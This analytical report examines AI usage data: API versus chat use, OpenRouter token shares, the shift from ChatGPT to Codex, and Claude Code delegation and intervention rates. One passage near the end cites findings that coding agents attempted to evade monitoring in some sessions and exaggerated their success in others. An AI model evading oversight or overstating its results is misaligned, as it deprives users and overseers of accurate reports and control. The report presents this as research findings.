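| Model | The name of a small, cheap model |
| Standing instructions | "You answer complaints for a lighting shop. Label each one as damage, delay, billing or other. For damage, offer a replacement. Never promise a refund. If the customer mentions an injury, write only ESCALATE." |
| Input | The full text of the email, with the order number and delivery date from the shop's database |
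| Output format | Two fields, "label" and "reply" |
| Limit | 300 tokens |

A developer wrote the instructions once. The shop's software adds the email and order details to them and forwards the model's reply to the customer, perhaps hundreds of times a week. The employee could leave a lot unsaid and correct the model afterwards. The developer had to anticipate what might go wrong, because nobody will ask for a second draft and a mistake in the instructions can affect every customer who writes in.

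An API takes text in labelled fields and returns text in a form that another program can use, which is easier for software to work with than for a person. The model normally treats each request separately, so a program that continues an earlier exchange has to send the earlier text again. Anthropic charges Claude.ai subscribers a flat fee but charges API customers for every token they send and receive, so developers have a reason to send only what the task requires.

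### What Anthropic's API customers ask for

Anthropic first published figures on its API traffic in September 2025, using data from August. It reported that automation accounted for 77% of the API records and augmentation for 12%, while use of Claude.ai was split almost evenly between the two. The difference appeared across many kinds of work, with automation the more common pattern for 97% of the tasks in the API sample and 47% of those on Claude.ai.

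Much of this gap comes from how people reach the model. The shop's API request would count as directive, because the shop hands over a whole task and the exchange ends after one reply. The employee's chat would probably count as task iteration, even though the shop wants the same letter in both cases.

The mix of tasks differed less than the style of use. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API records and 36% of Claude.ai conversations, and office and administrative work made up 10% and 8%. Education made up only 3.6% of API records, compared with 12.3% of Claude.ai conversations; a student has no reason to write a program to get help with an essay. Arts and media, which includes much of the writing, made up 5.2% of API records and 8.2% of Claude.ai conversations.

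Anthropic also grouped the API records by content, without a predefined list of categories. Fixing web applications and solving other technical problems in software each made up about 6% of the records, and building or testing AI systems about 5%. Marketing and journalistic content made up 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data 1.9%.

The next report, published in January 2026 with data from November, added measures of purpose, difficulty and success. These are Anthropic's figures:

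| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Work use | 46% | 74% |
| Directive use | 32% | 64% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and entertainment | 11% | 6% |
| Estimated time for a person working alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Tasks that Claude judged successful | 67% | 49% |

Another chapter of the same report puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API records and 34% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic doesn't explain why the chapters differ, but they would if one left out records that matched no occupation. The gap between the API and Claude.ai is 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the chapter, and either way is wider than in August.

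Office work grew too. Unsolicited, personalized sales emails to businesses made up 0.47% of API records, drafting replies to business correspondence 0.28%, invoice-processing systems 0.24%, and sorting emails under set labels 0.23%. Each share is small, but all four are routine jobs a company can run in the background.

Anthropic suggests that Claude.ai users succeed more often than API users because they can clarify a request and correct mistakes along the way. Part of the gap may also come from the API sample, which consists of single prompts with their replies, some from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude assesses each reply in isolation, so it may count one that completes only one step of a job as a failure. Because of this sampling, the shorter API task times don't show that businesses give Claude easier jobs. Anthropic checked its API classifiers on internal and artificial examples,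 which it acknowledges do not fully represent real traffic.

### Why so much of it is code

Coding suits the API partly because the necessary information is already digital and in one place. When the task is to reorganize part of an application, a program can send Claude the relevant files. If the task is to develop a sales strategy for an important client, the program can send the customer database, but the people who deal with that client may never have written down much of what matters.

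Anthropic looked for signs of this constraint in the length of API inputs and outputs. Across tasks, an input 1% longer went with an output 0.38% longer, so a task with twice as much input as another would have about 30% more output. Anthropic treats long outputs as a rough sign of complexity and concludes that companies with scattered or unwritten information may struggle to use AI for complex work. Because the comparison is between different tasks, it doesn't show that giving Claude more information for the same task would produce a better or longer answer.

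Cost seems to have only a small effect on which tasks businesses use Claude for. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more per request than sales tasks, yet businesses use Claude for them far more. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 10% higher cost was associated with about 3% less use. Anthropic calls this analysis preliminary, but the result is plausible, because a few extra cents will rarely stop a company from sending a request that saves a programmer half an hour.

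API customers match the model to the task more than chat users do. According to Anthropic, as of February 2026, use of Opus, its most capable and expensive class of model at the time, was 2.8 percentage points higher on the API for each extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task. On Claude.ai, it was 1.5 points higher. A developer can set a program to use a cheap model for sorting emails and an expensive one for writing code, while someone in a chat app may never open the model menu.

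### Coding leaves the chat window

Between August 2025 and February 2026, coding's share fell 18% on Claude.ai and rose 14% in the API. These must be relative changes, because a drop of 18 percentage points from August's 36% would have left Claude.ai at 18%, not the 35% that Anthropic reports for February.

A relative drop of 18% doesn't fit those two figures either, since it would lower 36% to about 30%. The mismatch probably comes from the newer list of occupations that Anthropic adopted for the February data. If Anthropic recalculated the August share with that list, the result would have been about 43%. In the API, a relative rise of 14% from August's 44% would bring the share to about 50%.

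Much of this move from Claude.ai to the API is programmers switching products. Claude Code counts as API traffic, so a programmer who switches to it moves from the chat sample to the API sample without writing any software that calls the API. Anthropic expects the migration to be an early sign of change in the affected jobs, because API use involves less human participation. But the API figures combine uses with very different degrees of participation, such as a programmer watching Claude Code work and a company processing invoices overnight.

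Anthropic also identified two groups of business workflows whose shares at least doubled between November and February. One is sales and outreach: researching which companies might buy a product, adding missing details to customer records, preparing material for salespeople and drafting cold emails. The other is trading, where programs use Claude to monitor markets or an investor's holdings, propose specific investments and tell traders about market conditions.

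Most of the financial use in Anthropic's August sample was programming work. Building financial software and tools for analyzing trades made up 2.3% of API records. In the newer trading workflows, Claude itself interprets the market and suggests what to buy, so an error can lead directly to a bad investment.

A workflow that has doubled may still be a small share of API traffic. Anthropic found these workflows by searching a sample of a million for tasks that had at least doubled and that appeared at least 300 times, so a task could qualify with a share of 0.03%. If the cold sales emails in the November data doubled from their 0.47%, they would still make up less than 1% of API traffic.

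### Why did the automated share fall?

Anthropic's March 2026 report describes coding as moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API. It also records that the automated share of API traffic "decreased sharply", which seems to suggest the opposite trend. The drop was recent, since automation still made up about three-quarters of API records in November. The report's main text doesn't give the size of the drop or a cause.

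Both findings can be true. Suppose the API handles 100 requests, of which 80 are automated. Programmers then move 100 coding requests from chat to the API, which raises the number of those requests that are automated from 45 to 60. Coding has become more automated, but the automated share of API traffic has fallen from 80% to 70%, because a smaller share of the new requests is automated.

That can't be the whole explanation, because augmentation should then have risen a lot, and Anthropic reports only a slight increase. The missing share must have gone to records that fit neither class, which were already common in the API data. The August figures of 77% and 12% leave 11% unclassified, compared with 3.9% on Claude.ai.

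Claude Code is a likely source of more such records, because it splits a coding job into many requests and Anthropic labels each one separately. A request that contains a file's contents and asks for the next step shows little about how the person and the model are dividing the work. This explanation fits the known facts best, but it depends heavily on the words "sharply" and "slightly", and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

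A different classifier could also have contributed to the drop. When Anthropic labelled its August 2025 Claude.ai conversations with two different Claude models, automation came to 49% with one and 45% with the other, according to its September report. A four-point difference would not produce a sharp drop by itself, although the effect might be larger on API records. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified, but it offers no evidence, and Anthropic's main text does not mention such a shift.

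The growth of sales and trading workflows can't have caused the February drop in the share of automated use, because these workflows are highly automated and would have raised it. Programmers probably weren't keeping more of the work for themselves either, since Anthropic's June report, which looks at whole Claude Code sessions, finds that people leave more decisions to Claude there than in chat. The drop is therefore weak evidence that businesses were relying less on automation.

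### A hundred trillion tokens from many models

Anthropic's data cover only Claude. OpenRouter has data on a wider range of models because it gives developers access to more than 300, from over 60 providers, through a single API. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

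The researchers had no access to the text of requests or replies. Their records show when each request arrived, which model handled it, how many tokens it involved and whether the model used a tool. To find out what people wanted, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced by running a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts. The labels cover only customers who agree to share data in return for a discount, and are based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

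That limit could distort the results. Many API prompts, like the shop's request, begin with standing instructions that can exceed 1,000 characters on their own. If a coding agent's instructions describe it as a programming assistant, the classifier may count everything the agent does as programming, even writing a blog post.

Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The first figure is doubtful because they also write that consistent labels became available only in May. The later figure is more reliable, but it is a share of tokens, not requests. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so with half the tokens, programming would account for only about 20–25% of requests.

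Requests of all kinds became longer on average. The typical prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the typical reply from about 150 to 400. By the end of the period, prompts were about 15 times as long as replies, whereas in WildChat the average reply was longer than the average user message. The two datasets count inputs differently, since an API prompt can include instructions, documents and earlier messages as well as the latest question. Those additions also account for much of the difference between API use and asking a question in a chat window.

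Most of the growth came from programming, where prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while other categories stayed fairly flat. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of a multi-step, agent-like process. Their averages can't establish that, because a minority of very long coding prompts can raise the average while the median request stays short.

### Role-play through the API

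API traffic in the OpenRouter data also includes non-business use. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and programming for 15–20%. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, so role-play on these models alone made up roughly a sixth of OpenRouter's traffic.

Nearly 60% of tokens in the broad role-play category concerned role-playing games, while resources for writers and adult content each made up about 15%. Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models attract role-play because they are easier to customize and often have weaker content filters. The share of role-play tokens going to companies' closed models fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn.

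Someone who talks to a fictional character in an entertainment app may not know that the app sends each message to a model through an API. To that person it is consumer chat, and the conversation can be as personal as any on ChatGPT. But the app's developer chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. A study limited to the model companies' own chat apps would miss these conversations, as would a safety test that treated all API traffic as office work.

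### Who chooses OpenRouter

OpenRouter is most useful to developers who want to compare models, switch between them or find the cheapest one that will do. A bank that has settled on one provider can contract with it directly, and a company that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need OpenRouter. Its customers are therefore a particular group, although Aubakirova and colleagues call their data a representative cross-section of how developers and end users work with language models.

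OpenRouter and Anthropic have both published figures on Claude use, which allow a rough check for bias in OpenRouter's data. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter, while computer and mathematical tasks made up about half of the records in Anthropic's own API data for November 2025. The gap doesn't measure the bias precisely, because counting tokens gives more weight to long coding prompts and the two sets of categories differ. But it suggests that use of even a single company's models can look much more technical on OpenRouter than in the company's own traffic.

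A promotion can also change the mix of uses. Elon Musk's company xAI had many users on OpenRouter, and programming often made up more than 80% of its tokens there. In late November 2025, after some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, role-play and academic questions increased noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to an influx of people who weren't developers, so comparing xAI's traffic before and after the offer would mostly mean comparing different users.

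## How much work do people now hand over to AI agents?

Coding agents account for much of the recent growth in API traffic, but request and token counts show little about what work people have handed over. That is easier to see by following one coding session from start to finish.

### From request to finished change

Suppose a programmer looks after the ticket website of a London museum. She opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the site's code and types, "Confirmation emails for summer tours give the start time an hour early. The website shows the right time. Find out why, fix it and add a test." In this invented session, the agent does the rest of the work before she types anything else:

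1. It searches the project for the code that writes confirmation emails. It reads that file and the one that displays tour times on the website.
2. It finds that the database stores times in UTC, which matches London time in winter but is an hour behind it in summer. The website converts the times, but the email code doesn't.
3. It edits the email code to make the same conversion.
4. It writes a test, which is a short program that checks whether a tour at 2 p.m. in July produces an email with the right time.
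5. It runs all the project's tests. The new one passes but an old one fails, because reminder emails use the same code and already added the missing hour themselves. They now give the time an hour late.
6. It removes the extra hour from the reminders and runs the tests again. This time they all pass.
7. It saves the edits as a commit, a labelled set of changes that programmers can inspect and undo, and writes her a short summary.

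She reads the changes and asks the agent to move the conversion into a file that other parts of the site can use. That starts another round of reading, editing and testing.

With a chatbot, she would have done the copying and testing herself and seen every step, although she might not have thought of the reminders. The agent chose which files to open and which commands to run, and it had changed two parts of the site's code before she read its summary. Someone has to act on a chatbot's bad suggestion before it has any effect, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone knows about it.

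*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions recorded up to September 2026. Agents usually start by reading and searching, move on to editing and running code, and most often finish with commands that save or publish the changes. Sessions average about 13 user prompts, with nearly nine agent actions per prompt. About one action in six edits or writes a file, and more than 45% are typed commands, such as those for listing files or running tests.

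### The move from ChatGPT to Codex

OpenAI released its agent Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool for programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by June 11, 2026. It divided users into people with individual accounts, people whose employers have business accounts, and OpenAI staff.

| | Individual accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
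|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved "skill" | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Growth in non-developer users since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |

Output tokens are the text a model writes. The first row covers 28 days of use of either product, and the figures for parallel agents and skills cover one week.

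Few individuals used Codex, but those who did used it so heavily that it produced about a sixth of individuals' text. In organizations, Codex already produced more text than ChatGPT. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026.

These token shares are only a rough guide to how much work people delegate, because the two products overlap. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. A turn is one user message and everything the model does in response. So some Codex use is ordinary conversation, and some ChatGPT use resembles agent work.

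Within organizations, engineers had shifted furthest toward Codex. It produced 88.3% of their output tokens as a group, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, counting those who never opened it. In legal jobs, the equivalent figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

OpenAI's own staff switched much earlier. By January 2026, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. Codex accounted for about 20% of output tokens in those departments in early April and about 75% a month later. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its staff have no usage limits.

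Johnston and colleagues suggest that OpenAI shows what agent use may look like once such obstacles are gone. But OpenAI's employees work on the product or alongside people who do, so they may find uses for it that an ordinary law firm would not. Constantin (2026) also points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure in the study comes from OpenAI. Two of the academics on the team worked on the study as paid OpenAI contractors.

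### Requests worth a day's work

The study found that a growing share of individual Codex users hand over long tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one that would have taken an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

Johnston and colleagues took a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, read their requests. For each request, the model estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI, but nobody timed a person doing the tasks. The researchers instructed the model to ignore waiting time, such as time spent on approvals, so an eight-hour estimate means a full working day of effort.

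To check the estimates, the team ran the same classifier on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each one. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates were usually longer than the fastest solvers' times, which is expected because those solvers are experts.

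This shows that the classifier can tell easy tasks from hard ones. It is weaker evidence that an eight-hour estimate is correct, because contest problems are self-contained and meant to be solved within a few hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took part in Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers, provides some support. Anthropic reports that METR compared Claude's estimates of task length with developers' recorded times from an earlier study and found a correlation. OpenAI's summary of the Codex study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), describes the company's own thresholds as directional and not exact.

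The study's counting method also affects the size of the increase. A user qualifies by sending just one long request in a month, so people who send more requests are more likely to qualify even if their typical request stays the same. Suppose one request in 200 is worth eight hours. Someone who sends four requests a month then has a 2% chance of sending at least one that long, and someone who sends 60 has a 26% chance, which almost exactly matches the study's two figures. Requests per user are unlikely to have risen fifteenfold in five months, so the requests themselves probably did get longer, but perhaps by much less than the twelvefold increase suggests.

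The estimates also measure what people asked for, which Codex may not have completed. In May 2026, the first message of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, because users often hand over the main job at the start and then ask for smaller changes.

### Who else uses agents

To find out whether the growth came only from programmers, Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to label each Codex request as software development, other work or personal use. They then assigned each user their most common label over 30 days. They checked the method on OpenAI staff, whose jobs they knew, and it put over 90% of engineers in the software development group and over 90% of sales staff in the other work group.

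The number of non-developers grew faster than the number of developers in all three groups of accounts. The growth figures in the table are so large partly because few non-developers used Codex in August 2025. OpenAI also made it easier to start by releasing desktop apps and opening Codex to its Free and Go plans. The team appears to have based the labels on activity in May and June 2026 and applied them to earlier months. If so, anyone who tried Codex in 2025 and gave up would be missing from the starting count, which would make growth look faster.

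Developers were still the majority, making up about three in five individual Codex users and two in three organizational ones in the study's detailed breakdown. People doing other kinds of work, including students, made up roughly 30% of individual users. OpenAI's June 2 announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), gives a lower figure of about 20% for "knowledge workers" among all Codex users, presumably because it defines or counts the group differently.

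According to OpenAI, these users mostly have Codex make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Some also use it for technical work they would once have passed to a colleague. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of what staff in business departments did with Codex was engineering or coding. For example, a finance analyst might have it write a small program that combines monthly reports.

Even so, software work was the largest part of Codex use in every type of account. Much of it involved tasks other than writing new code, such as explaining existing code, looking for faults, setting up computers and managing a project's stored versions.

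An agent launched as a general tool attracts a wider mix of uses. Johnston and colleagues cite *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, by Yang and colleagues (2025), which studied a browser-operating agent from the AI search company Perplexity. People used it for shopping, travel, media and job hunting as well as for productivity and learning. The safety problems also differ, since an agent that shops can spend money or give personal details to a website, while the main risk from a coding agent is damage to software and data.

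### Several agents at once

Because an agent can work for minutes or hours without help, a user can start a second task before the first is finished. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as running in parallel if they worked in separate threads and overlapped by more than 30 seconds. In the week studied, roughly a third of Codex users outside OpenAI ran agents in parallel, and most of those users never ran more than two at once. Within OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at once at some point that week.

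Use of agents is uneven, even at OpenAI. On June 11, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, roughly the total for three agents running around the clock. A person supervising that much work can read only a small part of it.

Codex users also save instructions, called "skills", for jobs they expect to repeat. A skill might contain a team's rules for its weekly report. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. Some skills come with Codex, so these users had not necessarily written their own. A saved skill can make a short request misleading, because "do the weekly report" may start a long procedure that someone wrote months ago.

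### Growth since June 2026

The number of people using OpenAI's agents has risen sharply since the Codex study, although OpenAI has changed what it counts. On June 2, it reported more than 5 million weekly users of Codex alone. Its later figures also include users of another product, ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI launches small business program* (Hall, 2026) reported 10 million users of the two together on July 21. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), put the figure at over 35 million a week by the end of September.

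The latest count, from mid-October, is over 40 million users a week. It comes from another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which retells a feature by the technology outlet Every. The report also says that the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July, so some newer users may have found the agent in an app they already had. They may hand over less work than those who sought it out earlier.

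ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The 35 million users of Codex and ChatGPT Work equal about 3% of that. The June study's figure was lower, at under 1% of individual users, but the two can't be compared directly because the later figure includes organizations and a second product.

### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

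Anthropic compared its agent with its chat products more directly in its June 2026 report, using a classifier to rate how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations scored high because Claude had to choose among many possible designs.

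Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. The difference appeared in 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared, and was 0.53 points for scripts and short pieces of code.

About two-thirds of the gap arose because people left more decisions to Claude Code than to the other product, even when they wanted the same kind of output. The rest arose because Claude Code produces more things that involve many decisions anyway, such as apps. If people had used both products to make the same things, the gap would still have been about 0.25 points.

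Blog posts illustrate the larger part. People make similar requests for them in chat or Cowork as in Claude Code, but take a median of 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. Over several rounds, the user may choose the angle, reject an opening and cut a paragraph. With one prompt, Claude makes all those choices before the user sees a draft.

Better models don't fully explain the difference. Opus, the more capable model, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations with the mid-range model Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. People who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate, so the product itself may not cause the whole difference.

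A gap of 0.37 on a five-point scale may seem small next to the change in the number of prompts, partly because Anthropic pooled Cowork with chat. Cowork is itself an agent, so including it probably raised the chat average and narrowed the gap. The scale also measures how many decisions Claude makes, not how long it works alone. Claude might spend an hour converting files in a fixed way and make hardly any decisions.

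Perplexity's products show a similar pattern. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared similar tasks in the company's Search product and its more independent agent, Computer. According to a summary by Johnston and colleagues, the agent did substantially more of the work, tasks took less time, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it.

### How often people step in

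People may still direct an agent after handing it a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, probably because they could describe a larger job precisely.

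SWE-chat gives a closer view, because outsiders can read its transcripts. The sessions come from programmers who installed Entire, a tool that records what they and their agents do, and published the recordings with their code. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the programmer, in each new prompt, objected to what the agent had just done. An objection could be a correction, a rejection of the work or a report that something was still broken.

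In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about half of all turns, objecting in about 46% and stopping the agent partway through in another 4.5%. Claude Code paused to ask them a question in only about 3% of turns.

The one-half figure includes many ordinary refinements. The museum programmer's request to move the conversion to another file would probably count as a correction, even though the agent had fixed the fault. Baumann and colleagues also warn against taking the model's labels at face value. But the gap between one-half and 3% is large enough to suggest that users are much more likely than agents to notice when the work needs to change direction.

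Users often interrupt an agent at a sensible moment, when it has written a plan and is about to start editing. The switch from planning to doing makes up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user steps in. Many users evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code.

Most turns in Claude Code sessions are short. The median lasts about 20 seconds, and nine in ten take less than 90 seconds. Only about one in 1,000 lasts 55 minutes or longer. This fits with the Codex results, because a user can send one very large request in a month and dozens of small ones. The single prompt behind a blog post is also not typical of coding sessions, which average about 13 prompts in SWE-chat.

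Agents write a growing share of the code people keep. In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user saved, a practice known as vibe coding. In 25%, the user wrote all the saved code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

Users still discard much of the code that agents write. About 59% of it ended up in the saved version, compared with 44% in the first release of the data in April. The later release covers more than three times as many projects and a smaller share of Claude Code sessions, so the increase doesn't show that any one agent improved by that much.

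More delegation may also mean more security faults. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each change. Vibe coding introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when they shared the work with an agent. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the agent, because the projects may differ too. For example, people might let an agent write a whole web application but write a small, well-tested library themselves.

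Some faults are in the agent's conduct rather than its code. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. Exaggerated claims matter more when the user relies on the agent's summary instead of checking each step.

The volunteers in SWE-chat are early users of a new tool who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. Programmers who work on private company code may work differently. The collection also misses sessions in which the user gave up and saved nothing, so it probably overstates how successful agents are.

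### Important work in ordinary chats

People bring both important and unimportant work to agents. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026, as part of Anthropic's pilot. The sample covers only consumer chat, not Claude Code or Cowork. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic used Clio to answer them for each conversation.

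One question was how much would be at stake if the work went wrong, taking into account whether a mistake could be undone, who would see the result and how much harm it could do.

| Level | Meaning | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private and easy to undo | 20% |
| Operational | Moderate effects, usually within a team | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or could be costly | 44% |
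| High stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal effects | 12% |

The top two levels add up to 56%, which is the basis for Anthropic's statement that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks. But 34% of all conversations contained no task to rate. If the 56% excludes those conversations, as it appears to, about 37% of all conversations were consequential or higher. High-stakes work was most common in legal and financial guidance, where it made up about 24% of conversations.

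Shao and colleagues rated 72% of conversations as led by the person with help from Claude, and 18.2% as ones where Claude did most or all of the work. A tenant who asks Claude for a letter to end a lease, supplies the terms and has two sentences changed is still directing the work, even though ending a lease is hard to undo. As the stakes rose, conversations grew from an average of 6.5 turns at the lowest level to 12.4 at the highest, and the share of users who took the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

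The 18.2% is far lower than Anthropic's automation share for chat, which has been a little under half, but the two schemes measure different things. Anthropic would still count work as automation if the user directed it closely with one detailed instruction.

Both Stanford results depend heavily on how well a model applied the definitions. The researchers tested each question on ten public WildChat conversations and revised the wording until the model agreed with them on all ten. This test was very small, and it used the same conversations that guided the revisions. Anthropic says some questions from its outside partners worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, although it doesn't say which questions.

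Claude was most likely to do most or all of the work when a job had a clearly defined product. It did so in 58.7% of conversations about making slide decks, 53.3% of those about converting documents and 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets. Slide decks and spreadsheets are also among the main things office workers now have Codex make.

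## How much of the shift is real, and how much comes from the way it is counted?

Programming makes up about 4% of ChatGPT messages, about a third of Claude.ai conversations and more than half of recent OpenRouter tokens. These figures cover different customers and products and count different things, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Two more figures, for Anthropic's API and Claude Code, make the mismatch clearer.

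| Service and period | Main users | Unit | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Individuals | Message | Computer programming | 4% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Chat users | Conversation | Computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Anthropic's API, November 2025 | Businesses and developers | One request and its reply | Computer and mathematical tasks | 46% |
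| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Developers | Token | Programming | Over 50% |
| Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026 | Users of a coding agent | Session | Writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents | 56% |

### Units, categories and customers

The unit explains much of the OpenRouter figure. Coding prompts are long, so half of the tokens may be only 20–25% of the requests.

Counting messages rather than conversations explains very little of the gap in coding's share between ChatGPT and Claude.ai. Coding would make up a larger share of ChatGPT conversations than of messages if coding chats were shorter than others, but for 4.2% of messages to become 35% of conversations, the average non-coding chat would have to be about twelve times as long as the average coding chat. Programmers who paste error messages back and forth tend to have long chats, so coding's share of ChatGPT conversations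 may even be below 4.2%.

Differences in how the companies define their categories don't explain much of the gap either. Anthropic's category and OpenAI's "technical help" both cover more than programming. By mid-2025, technical help made up only about 10% even of work messages on ChatGPT, less than a third of the Claude.ai figure.

Most of the remaining difference must come from who uses each service. Anthropic advertised Claude to programmers, whereas about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. That is too many people for most of them to be programmers.

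The product alone is also a poor guide to what people use it for. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 44% of sessions had a main purpose other than writing, fixing or testing code. In those sessions, people were running software, planning changes, exploring how a system worked, analyzing data or writing documents.

### Four ways for a share to fall

Comparing one service with itself over time avoids many of these problems. Its measured task mix can still change because existing users do different things, new users arrive with different needs, work moves to another product, or researchers change how they sample, label or count.

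Coding's share of conversations can fall even if no existing user changes their behavior. Suppose a hypothetical chat service has 1,000 users. Two hundred are programmers, who each have 30 conversations a month, 20 of them about code. The other 800 have five conversations each and never ask about code. Coding therefore makes up 4,000 of 10,000 conversations, or 40%. If 600 casual users then join and have three conversations each, none about code, the total rises to 11,800 and coding's share drops to 34%.

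The other three causes can produce the same figure:

| What happens | Coding conversations | All conversations | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| 600 casual users join | 4,000 | 11,800 | 34% |
| Existing users replace 600 coding conversations with other topics | 3,400 | 10,000 | 34% |
| Programmers move 910 coding conversations to an agent | 3,090 | 9,090 | 34% |
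| Researchers relabel 600 coding conversations as other work | 3,400 | 10,000 | 34% |

Anthropic also measured a drop in the share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai, from 40% to 34% between March and November 2025. It doesn't publish the number of conversations, so outsiders can't tell from this figure which cause was responsible. On ChatGPT, total messages grew so much that technical requests more than doubled in number even as their share fell by half. Programmers leaving therefore can't have been the main cause that year.

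### New people or new habits?

Anthropic's March 2026 report compares newer and older users, which allows a rough test of how much newcomers changed the mix of uses on Claude.ai. In February, the share of personal use was six percentage points higher among the newest users than among people who had signed up a year earlier. People who had been on Claude for at least six months were seven percentage points more likely than other users to use it for work. Their prompts were also harder to read, with each extra year since sign-up associated with almost one more year of schooling needed to understand them.

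Newcomers pull the average toward personal use, like the casual users in the invented example, but they probably don't explain the whole rise from 35% in November to 42% in February. If they were the only cause, personal use among established users would have stayed the same. Established users were presumably below the overall average of 35% in November, but by February people with a year's experience were at 38%.

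School holidays explain little of that difference. They account for about two points of the fall in coursework, and spreading those two points across all other uses would raise the personal share by less than one point. Established users themselves seem to have shifted by at least two points, but this is a small difference between two separate weeks.

Following the same accounts over time is a better test of whether people changed their habits. The ChatGPT study came closer to this by grouping users by sign-up date, and most of the growth in non-work use occurred within those groups. The groups still change somewhat, because some members leave and others start sending more messages. Even so, new habits seem to have contributed more to the shift than new users did on ChatGPT, and both probably contributed on Claude.ai.

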